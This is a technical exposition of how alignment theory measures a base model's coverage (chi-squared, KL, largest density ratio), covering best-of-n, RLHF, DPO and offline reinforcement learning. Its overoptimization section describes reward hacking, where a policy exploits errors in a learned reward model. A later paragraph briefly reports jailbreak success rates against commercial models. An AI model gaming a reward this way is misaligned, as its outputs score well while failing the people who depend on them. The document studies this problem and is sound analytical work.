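# Chi-squared, KL and density-ratio measures of base-model coverage in alignment theory

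## Choosing responses with a base model and an imperfect reward model

In the theory of language model alignment, coverage is the extent to which a model already gives probability to good responses. Many methods improve a model by sampling from it and keeping the best samples, or by training it on people's judgements of its samples. These methods depend on coverage because a thousand draws will almost never include a response that the model produces once in a billion. The model that supplies the samples is called the base model or reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and has usually had some supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Theorists measure its coverage in several ways, including the chi-squared coefficient, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the largest density ratio, which can give very different values for the same pair of models.

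### Prompts, policies and rewards

Given a prompt $x$, a model returns a response $y$, which may be thousands of words long. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each prompt a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a full response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Any particular long response therefore has a tiny probability, and the informative way to compare two models is by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it.

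The true reward $r^*(x,y)$ is a number between 0 and $R_{\max}$ that measures how good the response is. It might measure whether a proof is correct, whether a program passes its tests, or how well people like a chat answer. The algorithm cannot access the true reward, so it uses a learned reward model $\hat r(x,y)$, typically a neural network trained on human judgements.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge a method by its regret. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a response from $\pi$. If a method's output has distribution $\hat\pi$, its regret against a comparator policy $\pi^*$ is

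$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi).$$

The comparator can be any policy with high true reward. It need not be the best policy, because the best response may be so improbable under the base model that no sampling method could find it. If a bound holds for every comparator, the reader can weigh a comparator's higher reward against its greater distance from the base model. Ideally, the bound requires the base model to cover only the comparator, a condition that offline reinforcement learning theory calls single-policy concentrability.

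Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a meaningful numerical reward exists when people only say which of two responses they prefer. They score a policy by how often its responses win such comparisons rather than by expected reward, and this changes which methods are optimal.

### Best-of-n, RLHF and DPO

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the base model, scores each with $\hat r$, and returns the highest-scoring one. It involves no training, and $n$ is its only setting. It can return only a response it has drawn, so it makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as the base model does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the KL divergence of its output from the base model as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is about 6 nats (units of natural logarithm)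 for $n = 1{,}000$ and only 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. In the standard version, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, set out, annotators see two base-model responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that they prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and developers fit $\hat r$ to the labels by maximum likelihood. They then train a policy to maximize

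$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the base model, and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact maximizer multiplies each base-model probability by $\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. In practice, a policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) searches for this maximizer.

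Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rests on reading the maximizer's formula backwards: if $\pi$ is the optimal policy for some reward, then that reward equals $\beta \log (\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only such differences. So DPO fits the policy directly to the labels by maximizing, over all pairs of a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, the sum of

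$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right).$$

### Overoptimization

Each of these methods increases a learned reward, explicit or implicit, in the hope of increasing the true reward too. At first both rise, but past some point the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

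Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing against an imperfect reward model by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, optimized against these smaller models, and tracked the score under the original "gold" model. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score followed $d(a - b\,d)$ for best-of-n and $d(a - b\log d)$ for reinforcement learning, with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and then falls. They chose its form using runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended $n$ to 60,000.

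The same experiments give a first reason to be wary of KL as a measure of distance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both while true reward was rising and after it began to fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. A policy can move far from its starting point in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, well-targeted shift can change its behaviour drastically.

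Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

The trouble starts with where the training data come from. Annotators judge samples from the base model, so the learned reward is accurate on the responses that the base model commonly produces, and nothing ties it to the truth elsewhere. The usual measure of its quality has the same blind spot. The reward-model error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ satisfies

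$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big],$$

an average over base-model samples. Suppose that $\hat r$ is exact except on one worthless response, which has probability one in a million and to which $\hat r$ gives a reward of 1, more than to anything else. Then $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is 0.001, an excellent figure. Best-of-n with 100 draws will come across the bad response about once in 10,000 runs. With a million draws it returns that response 63% of the time.

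How much damage this does with real models depends on the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues ran best-of-n with 8,192 draws on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the base. Accuracy was 5.6% below the base model's when OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, chose the responses, and 13.1% above it when the 7-billion-parameter ARMO-RM chose them.

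More preference data delays the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. They prove that with $m$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most roughly $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log m\}}$. The bound depends on $\log m$ because the data provide no information about responses that appear in no comparison. Doubling the largest useful KL budget therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons. Independence is a drastic assumption, since a real reward model generalizes between similar responses. The law has better support from experiments, where it fit the measured rewards with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and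 up to 300,000 comparisons.

### Measures of coverage

The dangerous responses are those that a policy favours and the base model rarely produces. The density ratio

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is how many times likelier a response is under the comparator than under the base model. If the base model gives a response no probability at all and the comparator gives it some, $w$ is infinite and no amount of sampling will help. Every measure of coverage below is a summary of $w$. The formulas are for a fixed prompt, which drops out of the notation.

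The **uniform coefficient** is the largest value of the ratio,

$$C_\infty = \sup_y\, w(y).$$

$L_\infty$ concentrability is the maximum, over all responses, of the comparator's probability of giving a response divided by the base model's. A single response can make it enormous, even one that the comparator hardly ever gives.

Averaging the ratio over the comparator's responses gives the **chi-squared coefficient**,

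$$C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[w] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2] = 1 + \chi^2, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)^2\big].$$

The second expression follows from the first because an average under $\pi^*$ is an average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with weights $w$. The third follows because $w$ averages to 1 under the base model, which also makes the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ the variance of $w$ over base-model samples. The coefficient measures how many times more likely a response is under the comparator than under the base model, averaged over the comparator's responses, so a large ratio counts only in proportion to the probability the comparator gives that response.

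Papers scale the chi-squared divergence differently and use different coefficients related to $C$. Huang, Block and colleagues and Huang, Zhan and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the divergence, so $C$ equals one plus twice their divergence. Sriraman and Block leave the factor out, as does *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025), where the divergence is the average ratio minus 1. From here on $\chi^2$ has no ½, and $C = 1 + \chi^2$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues call $C$ the $L_1$ coefficient, which fits an average of the first power of $w$ under the comparator. In *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023) use the second power under the data distribution and call their coefficient $\ell_2$ concentrability. It is the square root of $C$, so a bound proportional to it grows like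 $\sqrt{C}$.

The **KL divergence** averages the logarithm of the ratio,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log w].$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio $w$, so it reflects the typical order of magnitude of $w$ and is much less sensitive to extreme values than the chi-squared divergence. A ratio of a million, for example, enters the average as 13.8, its natural logarithm. The RLHF penalty uses the same formula, with the policy being trained in place of the comparator.

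An average can hide a few very large ratios among many small ones. The **coverage profile** keeps them in view by asking how often the ratio reaches a threshold $M$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_M = \Pr_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[w(y) \ge M\big].$$

The coverage profile is the share of the comparator's responses whose density ratio $w$ is at least $M$, meaning that they are at least $M$ times rarer under the base model than under the comparator. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, tie the threshold $M$ to the number of draws in best-of-n. They also note that the profile describes the tail of the distribution of $\log w$, while KL is the mean of that distribution.

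Finally, the **excess-ratio divergence** adds up only the part of the ratio above the threshold,

$$E_M = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\max(w - M,\, 0)\big] = \sum_y \max\big(\pi^*(y) - M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),\, 0\big).$$

$E_M$ is the amount of probability the comparator $\pi^*$ loses if it is trimmed to at most $M$ times the base model everywhere. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) also calls it the hockey-stick divergence, a name that fits the graph of $\max(w-M,0)$, which is flat up to $M$ and then rises in a straight line. $E_M$ never exceeds $\mathrm{Cov}_M$, because $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ counts the whole probability of each response whose density ratio is above $M$, while $E_M$ counts only the excess. $E_M$ is zero when $M$ is at least $C_\infty$.

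Several of these coverage measures are f-divergences, the family used in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023). An f-divergence has the form $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(w)]$, where $f$ is a convex function and $w$ is the density ratio. Taking $f(w) = (w-1)^2$ gives $\chi^2$, $w\log w - w + 1$ gives KL, and $\max(w-M,0)$ gives $E_M$. These measures differ in how fast $f$ grows when $w$ is large.

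### What an algorithm may do, and what it costs

A claim that no algorithm can beat some bound depends on what algorithms are allowed to do. Huang, Block and colleagues give them **sample-and-evaluate access**. For a given prompt, the algorithm draws $N$ responses from the base model and receives the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and the learned reward $\hat r(x,y)$ for each one. It cannot inspect the weights of either model. Its efficiency is measured by $N$, regardless of architecture or hardware. Sriraman and Block use nearly the same definition, without the probabilities, and justify it by noting that inference software in practice samples and scores many responses in parallel. Best-of-n fits either version, since it needs only the rewards. For RLHF and DPO, the corresponding measure is the number of labelled comparisons.

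Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the batch contains a good response, but it doesn't correct $\hat r$. Even with unlimited sampling, some regret can remain because the reward model is wrong about responses that the base model rarely generates. Which summary of the density ratio determines how small the regret can be, and how many samples are needed to reach that minimum?

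## How far the coefficients differ and which can be estimated

The KL divergence is never larger than the chi-squared coefficient, which is never larger than the largest density ratio, but the three can differ greatly. Two models can have a KL divergence close to zero and a chi-squared coefficient in the thousands.

### Why KL is always the smallest

The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Apply this to the density ratio $w$ over the comparator's responses, and then use the fact that an average cannot exceed the largest value:

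$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log w] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[w] = \log C \;\le\; \log C_\infty.$$

Both steps are equalities only if $w$ has the same value on every response that the comparator gives.

All three quantities belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. For an order $\alpha > 0$ other than 1, the definition is

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \sum_y \pi^*(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

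At $\alpha = 2$ the sum is the average of $w$ under the comparator, so $D_2 = \log C$. The formula tends to KL as $\alpha$ tends to 1, and to $\log C_\infty$ as $\alpha$ tends to infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that $D_\alpha$ never decreases as $\alpha$ rises, which gives the chain above again. A higher $\alpha$ puts more weight on the largest ratios. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 apart, KL is 0.5 and $\log C$ is 1, but $C_\infty$ is infinite because the ratio grows without limit in the tail. Block and Polyanskiy avoid uniform bounds for much the same reason. With Gaussian noise there may be no finite bound, and in high dimensions a finite bound may be too large to be informative.

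There is no general inequality in the other direction. A small KL limits $C$ only if something else limits the ratio. Suppose that $w$ never exceeds $M$. The function that defines $\chi^2$, divided by the one that defines KL, is $(w-1)^2/(w\log w - w + 1)$, and this quotient increases with $w$. Hence

$$\chi^2 \;\le\; \frac{(M-1)^2}{M\log M - M + 1}\;\mathrm{KL}.$$

For $M$ of a million, the factor in front of KL is about 78,000.

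### The rare-set example

One example comes close to that limit. Suppose that the comparator puts probability 0.01 on a set of responses to which the base model gives probability $10^{-8}$, and that it keeps the base model's proportions everywhere else. The ratio is then $10^6$ on the rare set and almost exactly 0.99 elsewhere, so

$$C_\infty = 10^6, \qquad C \approx 0.01\times 10^6 + 0.99\times 0.99 \approx 10{,}001,$$

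$$\mathrm{KL} \approx 0.01\times\log 10^6 + 0.99\times\log 0.99 \approx 0.128 \text{ nats}.$$

The two models agree on 99% of the comparator's responses. KL mostly reflects that agreement, while the chi-squared coefficient $C$ comes almost entirely from the other 1%. If the base model's probability for the rare set fell from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-16}$, $C$ would rise by a factor of a hundred million and KL would rise by 0.18 nats.

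Each coefficient also leaves out information that the others capture. Three other comparators each match the rare-set example on one coefficient but differ greatly from it on the rest.

| Comparator | $C_\infty$ | $C$ | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-set example | 1,000,000 | 10,001 | 0.128 |
| Rare set with probability 0.0001 under the comparator and $10^{-10}$ under the base model | 1,000,000 | 101 | 0.0013 |
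| Base model restricted to an event of probability 1/10,001 | 10,001 | 10,001 | 9.2 |
| Base model restricted to an event of probability 0.88 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.128 |

The first two comparators have the same largest ratio, although one uses its rare set a hundred times as often as the other. The chi-squared coefficient is about the same for a comparator with 1% of its responses in a region the base model almost never reaches and for one whose every response is ten thousand times less likely under the base model than under the comparator. KL has the same value for the rare-set comparator and for one that only drops the worst 12% of the base model's responses. Reward errors on such a rare set barely affect the average error, and base-model samples almost never reach it.

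### Right-or-wrong rewards

On many math and programming tasks the reward is simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $p$ be the base model's pass rate on a prompt, meaning the probability that a single sample is right. A natural comparator is the base model conditioned on being right, which drops the wrong answers and scales up the rest. Every response it gives has a ratio of $1/p$, so for one prompt

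$$C = C_\infty = \frac1p, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log\frac1p.$$

In this case, each measure determines the others. Van Erven and Harremoës show more generally that if a distribution is conditioned on an event of probability $p$, the result has a Rényi divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from the original at every order.

This comparator also has the best coverage of any policy that is always right. Grouping all right answers into one outcome and all wrong answers into another cannot increase a Rényi divergence. After grouping, every such policy has a divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from the base model, so its original divergence is at least that large. A comparator that always gives one particular proof has larger coefficients if the base model can produce many.

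With more than one prompt the measures separate again, because $C$ averages $1/p$ over prompts and KL averages its logarithm. Suppose that the pass rate is 0.5 on 90% of prompts and 0.001 on the other 10%. Then

$$C = 0.9\times 2 + 0.1\times 1000 \approx 102, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = 0.9\log 2 + 0.1\log 1000 \approx 1.3 \text{ nats},$$

and the supremum is 1,000. The hard prompts supply 98% of $C$ and about half of KL. The average pass rate is 45%, and someone who took its reciprocal as a summary of coverage would get 2.2.

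### Growth with length

The gaps grow with response length. If a response's tokens are independent, its density ratio is the product of the tokens' ratios, and the average of that product is the product of the averages. So the per-token values of $C$ multiply, while those of KL, like those of every Rényi divergence, add. A coefficient of 1.05 per token gives $C = 1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000$ over 200 tokens, with a KL of at most $200\log 1.05 \approx 9.8$ nats. Over 2,000 tokens, $C$ is about $10^{42}$ and KL is at most 98 nats.

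The actual KL is usually about half of that ceiling. For two nearby distributions in a smooth parametric family, van Erven and Harremoës show that $D_\alpha$ is roughly proportional to $\alpha$, which makes $\log C$ about twice KL. KL is then about 4.9 nats in the 200-token case. The log ratio of a whole response is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is roughly normal around 4.9. A typical response is therefore about 130 times more likely under the comparator than under the base model. The average ratio of 17,000 comes from a minority of responses with far larger ratios.

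Real tokens depend on the ones before them. KL is still the sum of each token's expected divergence given the preceding text, but $C$ has no such simple decomposition. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the final KL between the data distribution and the model was proportional to sequence length. They also prove that this linear growth can be unavoidable. For a certain class of one-parameter autoregressive models, and for any method that picks a model from the class after seeing $n$ sequences of length $H$, some data distribution leaves a KL of at least $H/(4n)$ with probability at least one quarter.

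But length alone does not make coverage poor. If a base model writes a correct 2,000-token proof half the time, and the comparator is the base model's own distribution over correct proofs, then $C = 2$. The coefficients become very large when the comparator differs a little from the base model at every token, as it might if it wrote in another style.

### What pass rates reveal

Right-or-wrong tasks give the most direct estimate of coverage, because we can measure $p$ by sampling answers from a model and grading them. The number of very hard prompts determines whether we can also measure the average of $1/p$.

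In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) inferred the distribution of pass rates from how failure rates fall under repeated sampling. On one problem with pass rate $p$, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially in $k$. Averaged over a benchmark, however, the failure rate often falls only as a power of $k$, roughly $k^{-b}$. They prove that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of pass rates near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, so that a few very hard problems stay unsolved long after the others. They found tails of this kind in the pass rates of the Pythia models on 128 competition math problems, and in the success rates of jailbreaks against several commercial models on 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B Instruct had no such tail, because every prompt produced a successful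 jailbreak within the sampling budget.

The exponent $b$ determines whether $C$, the mean of $1/p$, is finite. Near $p = 0$, the integrand behaves like $p^{b-2}$, so the integral diverges if $b \le 1$. KL, the mean of $\log(1/p)$, is finite for every positive $b$. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) report in *More Bang for the Buck* that $b$ is more often below 1 for language models. They measured $b = 0.34$ for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. If pass rates had density $b\,p^{b-1}$ over the whole range from 0 to 1 with this value of $b$, KL would be $1/b \approx 2.9$ nats and $C$ would be infinite.

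The infinite value is an extrapolation, since a benchmark has finitely many problems and its average of $1/p$ is finite as long as every pass rate is positive. But that average is not stable. Under the same density, the hardest of 164 problems would typically have a pass rate of about 3 in 10 million, and that problem alone would add about 20,000 to $C$. A larger benchmark would probably contain an even harder problem and have a larger $C$.

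The average of $1/p$ is also the expected number of attempts per problem when someone retries each problem until it is solved. Meir and colleagues show that with $b < 1$ the number of problems solved this way grows only as the $b$-th power of the number of attempts. They propose trying every problem once before returning to the unsolved ones. In a very large pool, the average number of attempts per solved problem is then the reciprocal of the average pass rate, which in the two-group example above is 2.2 instead of 102. On SWE-bench Lite, where a coding agent tries to fix real GitHub issues, this method solved the same share of problems with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

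Estimating $C$ from a limited number of samples is hard because the prompts that matter most have the fewest successes. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out that a pass rate below $1/n$ will probably look like zero in $n$ samples. It used at least 16,384 samples per problem from each model, continuing until there were ten successes or 32,768 samples. Ten successes determine $1/p$ to within about a third, and a problem with no successes contributes an unknown amount. No statistic computed from a fixed number of right-or-wrong outcomes can be an unbiased estimate of $1/p$, because its expected value is a polynomial in $p$ and so stays bounded as $p$ approaches zero, while $1/p$ does not.

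Estimation errors on hard prompts affect KL much less than they affect $C$. In the two-group example, mistaking the pass rate of 0.001 for 0.01 would lower the estimate of $C$ from 102 to 12, but the estimate of KL only from 1.3 to 1.1 nats.

One way around the resolution limit is to assume a shape for the distribution of pass rates. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume a beta distribution and fit its two parameters to the counts of successes and attempts by maximum likelihood. They also give further attempts to the problems that look hardest, because results on easy problems are little help in predicting success after many attempts. Using 10,000 samples in total, they predicted the share of problems solved within $k$ attempts (pass@k) more accurately than earlier methods, judged against a set of 10,000 samples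 for every problem. The adaptive allocation clearly helped on some synthetic data, but they could not easily isolate its benefit on real benchmarks.

A good prediction of pass@k still leaves $C$ open, because

$$C = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\big(1 - \text{pass@}k\big),$$

and the sum runs past every $k$ that anyone has measured. Take a beta distribution with parameters $b$ and 1. Lowering $b$ from 1.2 to 1.02 raises $C$ from 6 to 51, and at $b = 1$ it becomes infinite. KL moves from 0.83 nats to 1.

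A pass rate also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of each token choice. At temperature zero the model always picks its most likely token, so $p$ is either 0 or 1 and $C$ for that prompt is either infinite or 1. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four models with up to 20 billion parameters. As the temperature rose, the pass rate on nearly every question either started at 1 and declined, or started at 0, climbed to a single peak and then declined. The range of temperatures that gave at least half of the best pass rate shrank only logarithmically with question difficulty. Within that range, the choice of temperature changes $1/p$ by at most a factor of two. Outside it the change can be much larger, so the "base model" in a coverage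 coefficient has to mean a model together with its sampling settings.

*Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) gives a further reason not to take a count of zero as proof that the right answer is out of the model's reach. Across four open-weight models and three reasoning benchmarks, six deterministic decoding runs solved 10% to 29% of the problems that six random samples with the same compute had failed to solve. Six samples are few, however, since a problem with a 10% pass rate goes unsolved in six attempts 53% of the time. A successful deterministic run also does not show that random sampling would often succeed.

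### Estimates from density ratios

When right answers do not define the comparator, an estimate needs the density ratio itself. For the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, the ratio has a known form:

$$w(y) = \frac{e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,\hat r]}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

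Every term is an average over the base model's responses, so one can estimate the KL of the optimized policy before training anything. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find the highest learned reward available at each level of KL. The error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough in tests on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and on safety with a 7-billion-parameter model. Convergence was slower when $\beta$ was small and the policy was far from the base model, because a few high-reward samples then receive most of the weight in the average. The estimate is for the policy that the learned reward favours, which need not be a good comparator.

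The same samples also yield an estimate of the chi-squared coefficient, through

$$C = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{2\hat r(y)/\beta}\big]}{Z^2}.$$

But the numerator squares weights that are already very uneven, and the variance of its estimate depends on their fourth power. Suppose the learned reward is normally distributed over base-model samples, and $\beta$ is such that KL is 1 nat and $C$ is 7.4. By a standard variance calculation, estimating KL with a standard error of 0.1 nats then requires about 2,000 samples, while estimating $C$ with a standard error of 10% requires close to 300,000. Bounded rewards reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

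If the comparator is a trained model whose probabilities are available, one can draw responses from it and average $w$ to estimate $C$, or $\log w$ to estimate KL. In the example of 200 independent tokens, 1,000 draws give KL to within about 0.1 nats, but estimating $C$ to within 10% takes about 1.7 million. In the rare-set example, 1,000 draws from the comparator include about ten from the rare set, enough for a rough estimate of either measure, but a million draws from the base model miss the set 99% of the time. When they miss it, the estimate of $C$ is 0.98, although the true value is 10,001 and $C$ can never be less than 1. Sampling can only give a lower bound on $C_\infty$, since a response that nobody has drawn could have a larger ratio.

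### Coverage of an unknown data distribution

Estimation is hardest when the comparator is known only through examples, as with the people who wrote a training set. Chen and colleagues point out that in this case neither KL nor the coverage profile can be estimated in general, because both depend on the unknown probability of each response under the data distribution.

More examples do not help much in estimating KL or $C$ when responses are long. Suppose a base model is uniform over $2^{1000}$ possible texts, and a data source is uniform over a randomly chosen one-millionth of them. This source has a KL of 13.8 nats from the base model and a $C$ of a million, while a source identical to the base model has a KL of 0 and a $C$ of 1. A few thousand examples from either source look like random texts without repeats, so we can't tell from them which source produced them.

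Developers therefore measure cross-entropy, the average of $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the data. It equals KL plus the entropy of the data distribution, so it is an upper bound on KL, and a loose one if the data are varied. The entropy is the same for every model, so two models' cross-entropies differ by the same amount as their KLs, and developers can rank base models by KL without knowing any model's KL. This does not work for the chi-squared coefficient, because the unknown probability multiplies each term instead of adding a constant. Chen and colleagues name one exception to the general rule, distillation, where the data come from a teacher model that also outputs the log-probabilities of its responses.

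## Concentrability in offline reinforcement learning

The coverage coefficients come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm must find a good policy using only a record of past decisions and their results. Researchers use it where live experiments would be expensive or dangerous, as in medicine and driving, and they call coverage "concentrability". Early guarantees required a bound on the largest density ratio of every policy the algorithm might choose. Later work replaced the largest ratio with an average and, separately, required coverage of only the comparator policy.

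### Learning from a fixed dataset

In reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is less than 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total discounted reward of a policy $\pi$. Text generation fits this setup if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Alignment theory usually treats the whole response as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit with one prompt, one action and one reward.

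An offline dataset has $n$ records $(s,a,r,s')$, whose state–action pairs come from a data distribution $\mu$, which corresponds to the base model. A policy $\pi$ would visit the pairs with frequencies $d^\pi(s,a)$, and the mismatch between $d^\pi$ and $\mu$ is called distribution shift. The density ratio is now $w_\pi = d^\pi/\mu$.

Much of the early theory concerns approximate value iteration and approximate policy iteration. Fitted Q-iteration, a standard form of approximate value iteration, maintains a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In each round, it computes a target $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ for every record and fits a new $Q$ to the targets by least squares. The final policy is greedy: it takes the action with the highest $Q$ in every state.

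Least squares makes the fit good on average over $\mu$. The greedy policy may spend its time elsewhere, where the fit could be terrible. A limit on the density ratio connects the two. If $w_\pi \le C_\infty$ everywhere, then for any error function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[g^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w_\pi\, g^2] \;\le\; C_\infty\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g^2].$$

The root mean squared error under the policy is therefore at most $\sqrt{C_\infty}$ times the error on the data.

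Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit the original definition of the coefficient to Munos (2003). In their simplified version, $C_\infty$ must bound the density ratio for every distribution over state–action pairs that any policy could produce at any time step. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, used a discounted average of such coefficients over future steps. Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration comes within $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of the best policy, with probability at least $1-\delta$, given

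$$n = O\!\left(\frac{C_\infty\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}\right)$$

records. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate functions $Q$. The bound also requires that the expected targets computed from any candidate be themselves a candidate. The data requirement is linear in $C_\infty$, so for a fixed dataset the regret grows like $\sqrt{C_\infty/n}$.

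Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Chen and Jiang also prove that if the environment's dynamics are unrestricted, no data distribution makes learning possible with a polynomial number of records. For example, if each step offers two actions and paths never rejoin, there are $2^H$ possible states after $H$ steps, and any distribution over them gives some state a probability of at most $2^{-H}$. Text branches in this way, since every sequence of tokens is a different state.

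### Why every policy had to be covered

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give an inequality that shows which policies matter. Write $\mathcal TQ$ for the expected target computed from $Q$, and $\pi_Q$ for the greedy policy. Then for any comparator $\pi^*$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[\mathcal TQ - Q] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_Q}}[Q - \mathcal TQ]}{1-\gamma}.$$

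The first expectation is large if $Q$ is too low where the comparator goes. The second is large if $Q$ is too high where the learned policy goes, and a greedy policy favors actions whose values are too high. The learned policy depends on the data, so the proof needs a coefficient that holds for every policy the algorithm might return. Jamieson gives the same warning about the assumption in lecture slides on fitted Q-iteration for a University of Washington course.

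### From the largest ratio to an average

Xie and Jiang replace the largest ratio with its second moment under the data,

$$C_{\text{eff}} = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[w_\pi^2\big],$$

where $\Pi$ contains the greedy policies of all candidate functions. This is the chi-squared coefficient of the worst-covered policy in $\Pi$. It never exceeds the corresponding $C_\infty$, an observation for which they cite Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010). They analyse an algorithm that estimates the gap between $Q$ and $\mathcal TQ$ with the help of a second function class, and the number of records it needs is proportional to $C_{\text{eff}}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The factor $\sqrt{C_{\text{eff}}}$ enters their bound through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It multiplies the sampling error, which shrinks with more data, and also the error that remains when no candidate function is exactly right.

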